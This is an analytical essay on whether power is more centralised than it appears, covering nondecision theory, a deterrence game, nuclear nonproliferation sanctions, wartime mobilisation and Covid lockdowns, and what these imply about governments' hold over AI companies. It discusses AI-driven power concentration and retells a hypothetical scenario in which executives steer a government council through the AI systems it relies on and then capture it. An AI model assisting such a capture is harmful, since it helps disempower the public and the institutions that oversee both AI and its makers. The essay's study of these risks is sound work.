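# Would advanced AI centralise power, and why observers may underestimate how concentrated power is

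## The question and the essay that framed it

Power is more centralised when a dominant actor holds more of it relative to others. Within a country, the dominant actor is the government, compared with companies, associations and private citizens. Globally, the dominant actors are the strongest states, above all the United States, compared with every other country. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) care about both comparisons. Private companies build the leading AI systems, and any forecast of what those companies will do depends partly on a guess about what governments could make them do or stop them from doing.

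Power looks dispersed. AI companies decide largely for themselves which systems to train and when to sell them. Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) described two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He judged in June 2026 that nobody meaningfully regulates either race, so only money and physical limits hold them back. There are also nearly 200 independent countries, and most make most of their official decisions without another country openly interfering.

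Stefan Schubert argued in *Crises reveal centralisation* (2023) that this appearance is misleading. Schubert has a PhD in philosophy and an MA in political science, according to his biography on the Effective Altruism website, *Stefan Schubert*. He was a researcher at the London School of Economics when he published the essay on 3 May 2023. Most of his work concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. Many of its members worry about AI.

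Schubert thinks two habits of mind make power look more dispersed than it is. The first, which he calls naive behaviourism about power, is to assume that an actor's power corresponds directly to its official and easily observed actions, such as announced investments or enacted policies. He objects that weaker actors often hold back because they expect a stronger one to respond, which leaves no official decision to observe. The second, extrapolation from normalcy, is to assume that the power an actor seems to have in ordinary times is a good measure of its power in general. He replies that governments overrode the normal freedoms of companies and citizens in crises such as the Second World War and Covid-19. Someone with both habits would see companies carry out projects with large social effects, such as the internet, under loose regulation, and conclude that they have a good deal of power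 relative to governments and would keep it in an emergency. The same reasoning makes small states look powerful because invasions are rare.

He then applies this to AI. While AI systems remain fairly weak, times are fairly normal, and governments leave companies alone. But if the US government came to see AI progress as a security threat, whether by an American company or abroad, Schubert predicts that it "wouldn't sit idly by", and that the true structure of power would become visible. He gives reasons why the government may never come to see AI this way. One is that companies and smaller states can see an intervention coming, and may head it off by making their work look less threatening or keeping in close touch with officials. This makes the prediction hard to test, because government inaction would count against it if the government saw a threat in AI, but not if it saw no threat or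 if companies had already adjusted to its wishes.

The essay is short, contains no data, and gives each historical case only a sentence or two. However, it went against a common view among people close to the subject. Schubert remarked in a later forum comment that many in effective altruist and AI-risk circles had expected governments to be less involved. Opinion is still divided. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can), reports conversations with many alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Some were certain that government would not intervene in time to matter, and others were equally certain that it would.

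### Power, centralisation and concentration

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. The definition borrows from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. On either definition, an actor can have power without using it. For example, a government that could close a company has power over it even if it has no wish to close it. Schubert's question depends on this, because if power existed only when used, it could hardly be greater than it looks.

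The definition also covers two kinds of power. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes power-to, the ability to produce an effect, from power-over, the ability to make other people do what they do not want to do. A new tool can give everybody more power-to at once, but one side gains power-over at the other's expense, so the total amount of it is closer to fixed. The post also recommends the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power by source into ideological, economic, military and political power. People can convert one kind into another, as when a businessman funds a politician, but the kinds stay surprisingly independent. For example, a senior FBI official has a lot of political power but may still find it hard to become rich or famous.

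Schubert uses centralisation to mean which actor has the power. Power is highly centralised within a country when the government can get its way against everyone else there, and highly centralised globally when the strongest states can get their way against the rest. Centralisation can rise at one level and fall at the other. If the Chinese government took more control of Chinese AI companies, power within China would become more centralised, but the United States might lose some influence over those companies, which would make the world less centralised around the United States.

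Power concentration is the process by which fewer people come to hold more of the power, whichever institutions they belong to.

Suppose a government can requisition any factory, freeze any bank account and shut any AI laboratory, but only after a vote of the legislature. Courts can strike the order down, thousands of officials have to carry it out, and voters can remove the people who gave it. Power in that country is highly centralised, but it is not in a few hands. Now suppose the president begins to ignore the legislature and the courts, while the government's power over companies stays the same. Power is as centralised as before, but far fewer people decide how to use it.

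The second half of this example has a rough counterpart in reality. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the judgements of country experts to score how democratic each state is. Its score for the US legislature's constraints on the executive fell by a third during 2025, to its lowest level in over a hundred years, while the scores for elections held steady. The fall is evidence of a change in the balance of power between branches of the US government, but the scores do not show whether the government as a whole became stronger or weaker relative to American companies.

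Stead and Hobbs use the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for the worst case, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. This definition excludes a dictator who rises without the help of AI. It also excludes an AI company with enormous profits, if elections and courts still work and most people keep their say, and a regime that uses AI to strip most people of power but that a rival faction could still overthrow. Stead and Hobbs add that repressive regimes and severe inequality already disempower people on a large scale and kill many of them, so a situation can be terrible without meeting the definition.

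### How power is spread today

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours advises people on which global problems to work on. Its profile *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, opens with a handful of figures, some pointing to power being concentrated and some to it being dispersed. Most are still accurate, but a couple are out of date.

The profile says that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. The World Bank (2026) estimates 847 million for 2024, and the United Nations' *No poverty* gives about 826 million for 2026, or one person in ten. The profile also says that the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion between them, but this figure is now well out of date. International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026) lists Elon Musk at $891 billion, Jeff Bezos at $376 billion and Larry Page at $259 billion on 12 November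 2026, a total of about $1.5 trillion. According to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026), the ten largest fortunes totalled $2.8 trillion at the start of December, and all ten belonged to American men. Most of this wealth is in shares, and their market value fluctuates a good deal. The index that listed Musk at $891 billion listed him at $813 billion thirteen days later.

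On political power, the profile reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Nord and colleagues count six billion people, 74% of the world's population, in autocracies at the end of 2025. Another 2.2 billion lived in democracies, but only 0.6 billion of them lived in liberal democracies, where legislatures and courts also effectively check the executive.

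As evidence that power is dispersed, the profile mentions that global income inequality is falling, that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and that no company earns as much as 1%. The claim about countries is slightly off, since the LessWrong post puts the United States at 26% of world output, with 4.2% of the world's people. The claim about companies holds, because Walmart, the largest by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion output. Even that overstates Walmart's share, since revenue includes what it pays suppliers, whereas output counts only the value each business adds.

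The AI industry is much more concentrated than the wider economy. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

It is hard to judge how centralised power is from these numbers, because they measure resources and official institutions in fairly ordinary times, and Schubert warns against relying on that kind of evidence. Walmart's 0.6% doesn't show how Walmart would fare if the US government tried to coerce it, and shares are worth much less to an owner whose government freezes them. The figures do support the profile's weaker conclusion that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government in the world, makes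 all the important decisions. Hadshar thinks power is moderately concentrated at present. She told 80,000 Hours in an interview that if AI stopped advancing at its current level, she would expect concentration to stay within its historical range.

### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of AI and power tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim, Schubert's, is that power is already more centralised than it looks. This claim is about the present, so the future of AI has no direct bearing on it. Historians and political scientists have the relevant evidence.

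Another claim is that advanced AI would centralise power further. Advanced AI here means AI able to do most of the work for which organisations now need people, including research and administration. Schubert's essay does not argue for this claim. His prediction about the US government requires only that the government already has the power to intervene and would use it if it felt threatened. Someone could accept the whole essay and still think that cheap, widely available AI would strengthen companies and small states against the powers that now dominate them. Someone could also think that power is now as dispersed as it looks, but that advanced AI would concentrate it.

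Hadshar, and Stead and Hobbs, worry that a small group could capture power. Centralisation can happen without capture, because a government can grow much stronger while courts and voters can still constrain it. Capture can also happen without further centralisation, because a few officers could take over a government whose reach over society stayed the same. The 80,000 Hours profile includes an invented scenario in which centralisation comes first and capture follows. The US government, afraid of China, brings all American AI development under a single council of officials and company executives. The executives of the leading company then use the AI systems on which the council relies to steer its decisions, until they could seize control of it outright. By then, they can use the government's formal authority over the industry to get what they want.

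An observer who judges by ordinary times could be misled about all three claims, but for different reasons. If Schubert is right, power that already exists is hard to see in such times. The other two claims are about power that does not exist yet, and reasoning from the past would fail there if a new technology had changed who depends on whom.

The first claim bears on the third in two opposing ways. If governments are much stronger than they look, a company that tried to seize power would face an opponent it had underestimated, which is reassuring. But a stronger government would also give more power to anyone who took it over from within. The 80,000 Hours profile makes a similar point about policy, that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

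## Power that does not show in visible decisions

People can underestimate how centralised power is if they judge it only by official and visible actions, a view Schubert calls naive behaviourism. On this view, a government is powerful if it often passes laws and blocks products, and weak if it rarely does either. Few people would defend this as a theory, but more people reason this way out of habit, for example when they assume that a government that has never closed an AI laboratory couldn't do so.

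Schubert describes two ways power can work without leaving a public record. A strong actor may make a veiled threat, or it may do nothing, because the weaker actor knows enough about politics to see that a challenge would be unwise. Schubert credits Steven Lukes's book *Power: A Radical View* (1974) with showing that naive behaviourism is mistaken. But other scholars had begun this argument before Lukes, much of it about New Haven, Connecticut, and their contributions are more useful to Schubert than Lukes's own.

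### Who governed New Haven

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that sociologists studying American towns consistently found that power was highly centralised, while political scientists consistently found that it was widely spread. The two suspected that each group's methods had determined its findings in advance.

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl, the best-known political scientist in the dispute, studied how New Haven made decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and the nomination of party candidates. He roughly measured a person's influence by how often they got an important policy adopted, with or without opposition, or vetoed someone else's. David Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl found the most influential people differed across these three areas. Dahl concluded that no single group ran the city,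 a view that political scientists call pluralism. His evidence was a record of who got their way, which other researchers can check.

Bachrach and Baratz replied that such a record omits the proposals that somebody kept from coming up. One of their examples was a citizens' commission that advised on redevelopment. It neither initiated proposals nor vetoed those of the mayor, Richard Lee, and Dahl took this as evidence that it was virtually powerless. But Dahl had also noticed that Lee was good at guessing what the commission would support or reject. Bachrach and Baratz thought it might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would object to. They also complained that Dahl had not examined the decisions of the city's Board of Finance or their effects on the schools. Dahl had reported that mayors found it useful to appoint businessmen to this board, and that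 the city's leading businessmen opposed tax increases. If those men limited the budget, a study of who won arguments about education could easily have missed their influence.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) uses the term "nondecision-making" for situations in which a community's values, procedures and power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. A researcher cannot observe a decision that did not happen, but can often observe the grievance and whatever stands in its way. In the paper's example, taken from a study of a small rural town, school administrators kept serious complaints to themselves because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. On this approach, a researcher has evidence of power when people admit to a complaint in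 private and have a good reason for not raising it in public.

Lukes went further and argued that the powerful can also shape what people want, so that no grievance arises. The evidence for this kind of power would be a gap between what people accept and what is in their interests. One of his cases was Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with badly polluted air. To find that gap, a researcher has to decide what other people's interests really are. Baldwin objects that Lukes kept assuming that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. If it would have, a steelworker might have had sensible reasons to put up with the smoke. In the 2005 second edition of his book, Lukes accepted that people's interests are multiple and conflicting, and that he had described only one kind of power.

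Baldwin also thinks the critics treated Dahl unfairly. In 1957 Dahl had defined power as getting someone to do what he would not otherwise do, which covers silent influence. *Who Governs?* used six measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of them. If Baldwin is right, Dahl never held a naive behaviourist view of power, and at most one of his measures had the weakness that Schubert describes.

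Schubert's argument depends most on an idea that the political scientist Carl Friedrich described in 1937, the rule of anticipated reactions. People often adjust their conduct to what they expect someone else to do about it, so that person influences them without acting. Friedrich's example was the British Foreign Office, where a senior official, Sir Eyre Crowe, could remember only one occasion when public opinion had forced a change of policy. Crowe implied that the public had little influence. Friedrich replied that officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves, and rarely had to reverse course because they had usually guessed right. He thought even one visible reversal suggested that the same influence had shaped many decisions that never had to be reversed.

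Schubert's argument about AI depends on Friedrich's rule but hardly at all on Lukes. A company that shelves a product because it expects officials to object still wants to sell it, so nobody has changed its desires. This makes Schubert's position easier to defend, because claims about people's real interests are the hardest of these to test.

However, anticipated reactions can also work against the government. In New Haven, an elected mayor was adjusting to private citizens who supposedly held hidden power. In Friedrich's example, officials were adjusting to the public. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills he expects it to pass. All of his proposals become law, but this hardly shows that he has power over Congress. Similarly, a government that never loses a dispute with AI companies may only have asked them for things they were willing to give. Rejecting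 naive behaviourism means accepting that visible decisions are a poor guide to power, but Schubert needs further evidence to show that the hidden power belongs mostly to governments and strong states.

### A launch that never happens

A simple game shows why counting interventions can mislead. A firm decides whether to launch a new AI system, and if it does, the government decides whether to stop the launch. Both know what every outcome is worth to each of them. The government may be strong, meaning it would lose little by stopping a launch, or weak, meaning it would lose a lot.

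| Outcome | Firm | Strong government | Weak government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm launches, government allows it | 10 | −8 | −8 |
| Firm launches, government stops it | −5 | −3 | −12 |

Suppose the firm faces the strong government. If the firm launched, the government would stop it, because the government would lose 8 by allowing the launch and only 3 by stopping it. The firm can work this out. It would lose 5 by launching and nothing by holding, so it holds, and the government never has to act.

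A weak government would lose 12 by stopping the launch and 8 by allowing it, so it would allow it. The firm can predict this too, so it launches and gains 10, and observers again see no intervention.

One of the two governments got exactly what it wanted, and the other suffered a loss of 8. An observer who counted interventions would record zero in both cases and might conclude that the governments had equal power, whereas counting launches would reveal the difference.

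So far there are no interventions, because the firm always knows which government it faces. Suppose instead that it has to guess, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to the government being strong. The expected value of launching is then 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 10 − 15*p*. This is above zero only when *p* is below 2/3, so the firm launches only in that case. An intervention happens only when a firm launches against a strong government, which it would not have done if it had known the government was strong. Visible interventions therefore result from misjudgements by the weaker side, or at least from gambles that it lost. With these payoffs, a firm that puts the chance of a strong government at 60% is right to launch, even though it expects to be stopped more often than not.

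This can make the number of interventions fall as governments get stronger. Suppose there are many firms, each facing a different government, and every firm knows what share of governments are strong but not whether its own is. If 60% are strong, every firm launches, and 60 in every 100 launches end in an intervention. If 70% are strong, no firm launches, so there are no interventions. Someone who tracked only interventions would think that governments had lost their power, when firms had actually become too wary of that power to launch.

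Bachrach and Baratz similarly called the use of sanctions an "admission of defeat", because the threat has already failed by then. Their example was President Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur in 1951, which showed that Truman had failed to get MacArthur to go along with his policy in Korea. They added that punishing one person can restore power over others who see it. In the game, a single well-publicised intervention might raise every other firm's estimate above 2/3, and a long quiet period would follow.

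An observer also needs to know whether the firm wants to launch before treating its inaction as a sign of power. The game assumes that it does. If launching would leave the firm worse off even with the government's permission, the firm would hold under either government, and its restraint would not be evidence of power. In an example from Bachrach and Baratz, a sentry points his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. The gun makes no difference if the man stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries.

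A firm can also hold back by mistake. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the government is strong, it will hold back even when the government is weak and nobody would have stopped it. Bachrach and Baratz called this the rule of misanticipated reactions. The weak government gets its way for as long as its reputation lasts, so hidden influence can be real but more fragile than it seems to the people who defer to it.

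Even the weak government could stop the launch. It allows the launch because stopping it would mean a loss of 12, which is more than the launch's damage of 8. If the damage rose to 20, the same government would stop it. Launches that a government tolerates in ordinary times are therefore poor evidence of what it would tolerate in an emergency, which is Schubert's objection to extrapolation from normalcy.

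### The nuclear programmes that never started

Schubert's example from world politics is the spread of nuclear weapons. He says that countries wanting these weapons have found they have less freedom to act than it appears, and that the United States and other powerful countries have substantially reduced the spread without stopping it entirely. The record of sanctions seems to show the opposite, because the United States has sanctioned several countries for their nuclear programmes and most of them carried on.

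Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that the threat of sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons, and that this explains why sanctions often fail once imposed. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat credible, and the United States began regularly sanctioning states that sought nuclear weapons. From then on, a rational leader would weigh the risk of sanctions before starting a programme. Leaders whose countries relied heavily on the United States for trade or protection had a lot to lose, so they tended not to start. Leaders of isolated countries had less to lose, so some started and kept going after they were sanctioned. The countries under sanctions are therefore mostly the ones on which sanctions were least likely to work.

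Miller tested this with statistics on how dependence on the United States was related to the pursuit of nuclear weapons in countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He also compiled a new data set of US sanctions over nuclear programmes and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he reported that states dependent on the United States had been less likely to pursue the weapons since the sanctions policies began, but that the sanctions actually imposed had been largely ineffective. The game predicts both findings, because the threat deters states that believe it and have something to lose, so the sanctions are imposed on states it could not deter.

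The overall numbers fit as well. According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun one since. But a fall like this could have many causes, so the comparison between dependent and independent states is stronger evidence.

South Korea and Taiwan both faced serious threats from their neighbours, and both had already started programmes when they gave way to American pressure. In the game they would be firms that launched because they had underestimated the government. Miller concludes from his case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. The game leaves out this later step, in which a government warns a firm after the launch and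 the firm backs down. When that happens, there may again be no sanctions to count.

Evidence from outside nuclear policy shows the same pattern. Nooruddin (2002) complained that earlier studies of economic sanctions had looked only at cases where a government imposed them. He used a statistical model that estimates together whether a government imposes sanctions and whether they succeed, because something the researcher cannot measure, such as a target's stubbornness, may affect both. He found that the unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to succeed. This supports Miller's suspicion that the visible cases are unusually hard ones, though it does not show how many other countries gave in before facing sanctions.

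### The states that built the bomb anyway

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so American power over who gets them has limits. Most of the nine are weak evidence against Miller, because they had built or tested a weapon before the late 1970s, when he thinks the threat became credible. They are better evidence against a sweeping version of Schubert's claim, that the strongest states could always have got what they wanted.

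Even here, it is hard to tell whether a government is unable to stop something or unwilling to. In *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book on the subject, Andrew Coe notes that the United States seriously considered letting certain allies acquire nuclear weapons before it turned against proliferation everywhere. If the government does not mind a launch, its permission is little evidence of how strong it is. But Coe also notes that the Kennedy administration tried and failed to get France to give up its weapons.

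The American threat to stop protecting France is a good example of a sanction that was too harmful to use. Bachrach and Baratz quoted a journalist of the time, who wrote that President de Gaulle was building his own nuclear force under the protection of the American one. The obvious threat was to withdraw that protection, but doing so would have been a disaster for the United States as well as for Europe. The journalist concluded that the strongest member of the Western alliance had "amazingly little bargaining power" within it. In terms of the game, France was facing a government that would lose 12 by stopping the launch.

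In other cases the United States won a concession that fell far short of stopping the programme. Bell (2023) lists deals under which Israel, South Africa and Pakistan would not openly reveal their nuclear arsenals. Pakistan is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with Miller's argument, because it was an American ally with a relationship to lose and it built the bomb after the threat had supposedly become credible. Bell also counts successes that left a very visible record, such as persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear weapons they had after the Cold War.

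North Korea fits Miller's argument more easily, because it had little to lose from a break with Washington. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a threat works only if the person threatened cares more about what he would lose by disobeying than about what he would give up by complying. They gave the example of Black protesters in the American South who joined sit-ins despite the risk of injury, because the cause mattered more to them. A government such as North Korea's may similarly accept almost any sanction if it thinks its survival depends on a nuclear weapon.

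Threats also fail when obeying them brings no relief. Miller (2019) recommended that the United States make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful after a bargain, and sometimes also lift sanctions imposed for other reasons. Suppose the firm in the game expected to lose 5 even if it held, because the government would punish it over another dispute. It would then have nothing to lose by launching, however strong the government was.

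Cleary is more pessimistic than Miller. His *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews American attempts in the 1970s to dissuade countries from making nuclear fuel, with cases involving Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, and concludes that the record gives little reason for optimism. The two are partly discussing different outcomes, since making fuel brings a country closer to a bomb but a country can make fuel without building one. Cleary's cases are also ones in which American officials had seen enough of a problem to step in, which is where Miller would expect the threat to look weak. Still, Cleary's result is a reason not to treat South Korea as a simple success, because Washington may have prevented a bomb while having much less control over the steps that came before it.

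Some of what Miller attributes to American threats may have other causes. Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In Coe's view, each superpower expected that if it let its allies have the bomb, the other would arm its own friends, so the two colluded to stop nearly everyone. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that supplier countries began restricting sales of nuclear materials in the mid-1970s, around the time American policy hardened, so the effects are hard to separate. Both reviewers still found Miller's case that sanctions are effective convincing.

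Coe's point only slightly weakens Schubert's argument. If two superpowers rather than one kept everyone else from getting the bomb, power was less centralised around the United States, but still far more centralised than one would think from counting nearly 200 independent countries. Macdonald's point is a bigger problem for the argument, because a country that cannot buy the equipment is not holding back out of fear.

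### Can anyone refute a claim about unseen power?

The pluralists objected that arguments of this kind could be made to fit any evidence. Critics could call a group powerful if it won every dispute, and if it took part in none, they could say that nobody dared to oppose it. Dahl complained in 1958 that a believer in a ruling elite could always save the theory by placing another set of hidden leaders behind the visible ones. He conceded that an elite might shape people's opinions so thoroughly that it created a false consensus, but insisted that nobody could confirm this without examining a series of concrete decisions. His fellow pluralist Nelson Polsby asked how anyone could choose which of the countless things that never happen in a city needed explaining.

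The exchange over New Haven shows why they were worried. Dahl reported that none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for his study had hinted at a secret group of businessmen running the city. Bachrach and Baratz answered that people can dominate a city without being conscious of it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. That may be true, but then nothing the citizens said in the interviews could have counted against the theory. Debnam argued in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the idea of a nondecision had not become a useful tool, and that ordinary analysis of decisions could explain everything it was meant to explain. He also complained that the idea did not distinguish secret control by particular people from a general bias in a community's values, which nobody need have arranged.

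This is a good objection to treating silence alone as evidence of power, but it does not defeat every claim about unseen power. Such a claim means that the weaker actor would have gone ahead if the stronger one had been unable or unwilling to respond. Nobody can observe that for a single actor, but researchers can compare actors who have a lot to fear with actors who have little to fear, both before and after a threat becomes credible.

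Miller's argument could have failed such a test. If dependent states had pursued nuclear weapons as readily after the late 1970s as before, there would have been no sign that the threat of American sanctions deterred them. If interest in the bomb had fallen just as much among states with little to lose from sanctions, something else would have been the more likely explanation. His case studies also answer Polsby's question, because South Korea and Taiwan had begun programmes and so were known to be interested.

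This comparison is imperfect because states that depend on American protection may feel less need for a bomb of their own, in which case they would hold back even without a threat. Comparing such states before and after the late 1970s helps, because American protection was already in place before then. Miller also says that dependent states are more sensitive to norms that the United States promotes, so some of them may have held back because they had come to agree that more countries should not have the bomb. Bachrach and Baratz would not have called such influence power. It is still power under the broader definition, the ability to secure outcomes one favours, but it would be less reliable in an emergency, when a frightened government might change its mind about the norm.

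Miller's evidence shows that naive behaviourism is wrong in at least one important case, since someone who judged American power by how often sanctions had stopped a nuclear programme would have rated it far too low. It doesn't show that the same is true of governments' power over AI companies. To find out, a researcher would have to compare companies that depend heavily on a government, for contracts, chips or permission to operate, with companies that depend on it less, and see which hold systems back more. If the dependent companies launched similar systems just as soon, that would be strong evidence against Schubert's account. If they held back more, the researcher would still need evidence from inside the companies about why, since a company may also delay a system because it doesn't work yet.

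## What wars, pandemics and Suez are said to show

Hidden influence is hard to measure because there is so little to observe. In a crisis, the stronger actor often acts openly, so Schubert thinks crises are where it is easiest to see how centralised power is. He criticises extrapolation from normalcy, the habit of judging an actor's power by ordinary times. The steps below are a rough reconstruction of his argument.

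1. In crises, central actors (governments at home, the strongest states abroad) override smaller ones.
2. They already had the capacity to do so before the crisis.
3. Power is the capacity to secure outcomes, whether or not an actor uses it.
4. So power was already more centralised than ordinary conduct suggested.

Premise 3 is a definition, and the argument depends on the other two. Premise 1 could mean that central actors sometimes override smaller ones in a crisis, or that they usually do. Schubert means the latter, since he says smaller actors typically lose their freedom to act once a government or a powerful country thinks its security is threatened. On either reading, smaller actors are overridden only if they would otherwise have acted differently.

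Premise 2 is harder to establish, because nobody can directly observe unused capacity. Schubert accepts it because he thinks strong actors hold back in ordinary times largely out of liberal ideals and respect for other countries' sovereignty, rather than weakness. The speed of their response gives some independent evidence. A government that can enforce an order within weeks must be relying mostly on officials, laws and money it already had, while one that takes years may have built the capacity in the meantime.

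### The American war economy

In 1940 American car companies could still refuse to make weapons. Many executives would not convert their factories because they feared losing customers to competitors who kept making cars, according to the historian Christopher Tassava. When Walter Reuther of the car workers' union proposed that the big manufacturers switch to making aircraft, the companies and many federal officials rejected the idea. President Roosevelt had put William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, in charge of an advisory board on war production, but according to a reference article from EBSCO, Knudsen had no real authority and struggled to hurry the industry along. Defence spending that year was 1.6% of GDP. An observer could reasonably have concluded that a large manufacturer was free to refuse the president.

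This changed within weeks of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The government froze all car sales on 1 January 1942, and on 16 January Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct industry. Manufacturers stopped making civilian cars on 22 February, eleven weeks after the attack, and didn't resume until October 1945. *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, an article for history teachers, describes how workers used jackhammers to break huge machines out of factory floors and make room for new ones. The government kept a stockpile of 520,000 vehicles, which drivers it considered essential could buy with a permit. By April 1944 only 30,000 were left.

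The companies complied with little resistance. Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II* quotes a newspaper of the time, which reported that Detroit had accepted the ban with resignation and, in some quarters, resentment. The industry had expected a ban, but not such a short deadline.

The government also overrode consumers and workers. A column on the economics website VoxEU calls the result a "quasi-command economy", in which the military had first claim on all resources and the government forced 10% of the workforce into uniform at well below normal pay. Production of civilian housing and most consumer durables stopped. The government rationed petrol, meat, sugar, coffee, shoes and much else. The number of people who had to pay federal taxes rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945.

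The Office of Price Administration tried to hold prices at their March 1942 level. Tassava reports that inflation was 10.3% a year in the six months before April 1942, averaged 3.5% while controls were strictest, then jumped to 28% in the six months after June 1946. The jump suggests that the controls had been holding prices down. However, they worked less well than the official figures imply, because goods got worse and rationed goods became harder to obtain. The VoxEU column puts wartime inflation at 5% a year on official prices but 9% on alternative estimates.

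The military share of output is the best single measure of how far the economy changed. Tassava's figures are:

| Year | Defence spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.6% |
| 1941 | 5.1% |
| 1942 | 15.9% |
| 1943 | 32.2% |
| 1944 | 36.0% |
| 1945 | 37.2% |

The government achieved some of this through financial incentives rather than orders. Macmillan's textbook *Exploring American Histories* says that the War Production Board enticed companies with contracts that underwrote their costs, lowered their taxes and guaranteed large profits. Corporate net profits nearly doubled during the war. Securing an outcome by paying for it still counts as power under the definition in premise 3, but it is weaker evidence than orders would be that the government could have forced an unwilling company to make tanks.

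The government was also much better at stopping production than at directing it. Most historians credit the mobilisation's success to central planning, particularly the Controlled Materials Plan, under which the Board rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) disagree in *The Paradox of Planning*, although Rockoff once shared the usual view. They describe how earlier, more ambitious schemes broke down. Under one, officials rated contracts by urgency so that manufacturers would fill the most important orders first. But officials could not be blamed for delays to contracts they had given the top rating, so they gave it out freely, and contractors did the same for their suppliers. The government had to keep inventing higher ratings. The Controlled Materials Plan covered far fewer materials and left more decisions to others, and it became compulsory only in July 1943,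 when the United States was already beginning to cut back munitions production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think much of the coordination happened through the market, and compare the mobilisation to the gold rush of 1849.

They also point out that the Board gave up its most important power early on by letting the Army and Navy place orders without its approval. Tassava says American mobilisation was much less centralised than Britain's or Germany's because no single body had authority over both the civilian agencies and the armed forces. This is a limited objection to Schubert's argument, because the Army and Navy are part of the government. When a general wins a dispute with a civilian official over steel, the government does not lose power to companies such as General Motors.

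The car ban is strong evidence for premise 1, because the companies clearly wanted to keep making cars. It is weaker evidence for premise 2. The government stopped the assembly lines with an order and very little new administration, which suggests that it already had much of the capacity. But Landon-Lane and Rockoff say that Roosevelt could take only slow and halting steps until war was declared, and Congress gave him the power to reorganise federal agencies for the war only after Pearl Harbor. In 1940 the government could probably have stopped car production only with the support of Congress and the public, which it probably wouldn't have had. The capacity to ration materials was even newer, since the Board spent months looking for people who knew how to do it.

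### Closures and lockdowns in 2020

At the start of 2020, people in most democracies decided for themselves whether to leave the house, and shopkeepers decided whether to open. Within about three months, many governments had taken over both decisions. Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March, Spain declared a state of alarm on 14 March, and the British government told people to stay at home on 23 March. Governments closed schools, restaurants and most shops, banned gatherings and restricted travel. Few had done anything like this in peacetime within living memory.

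Researchers at the University of Oxford tracked these measures in most of the world's countries. Their stringency index combined school and workplace closures, limits on gatherings and movement, travel bans and similar policies into a score from 0 to 100. The index is useful for comparing how far and how fast governments went, but it measures the strictness of official rules, not compliance with them. A weak government can also announce strict rules, so treating a high score as proof of a powerful government would be the mistake Schubert calls naive behaviourism.

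The speed of the response is good evidence for premise 2. Many governments had emergency powers ready to use. Spain's state of alarm, for example, was already in its constitution. Guderjan, Kölling and Schnabel report in *Multilevel Crisis Management* that by the end of 2020 many countries with strong regional governments had declared a state of emergency, which authorised the national government to take charge of the response and intervene in regional affairs. An emergency clause that nobody has invoked for years is close to what Schubert has in mind: a power that exists in ordinary times but has little visible effect on ordinary conduct. But a government can have the legal power to act without the capacity to succeed alone. By the autumn, the Spanish government had realised that it could not contain the virus without its regions' cooperation.

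Covid is less clear evidence for premise 1. Staying at home was often in people's own interest, because they were afraid of catching the virus or passing it on. If a restaurant's customers had already stopped coming, the order to close overrode very little. The clearest evidence comes from people who plainly wanted to do something else, such as healthy young people who wanted to meet their friends or owners of businesses that were still busy. Total compliance would overstate how much governments overrode, because it includes people who would have stayed at home anyway. A researcher would have to compare people's behaviour just before and just after an order, or in neighbouring places with different rules.

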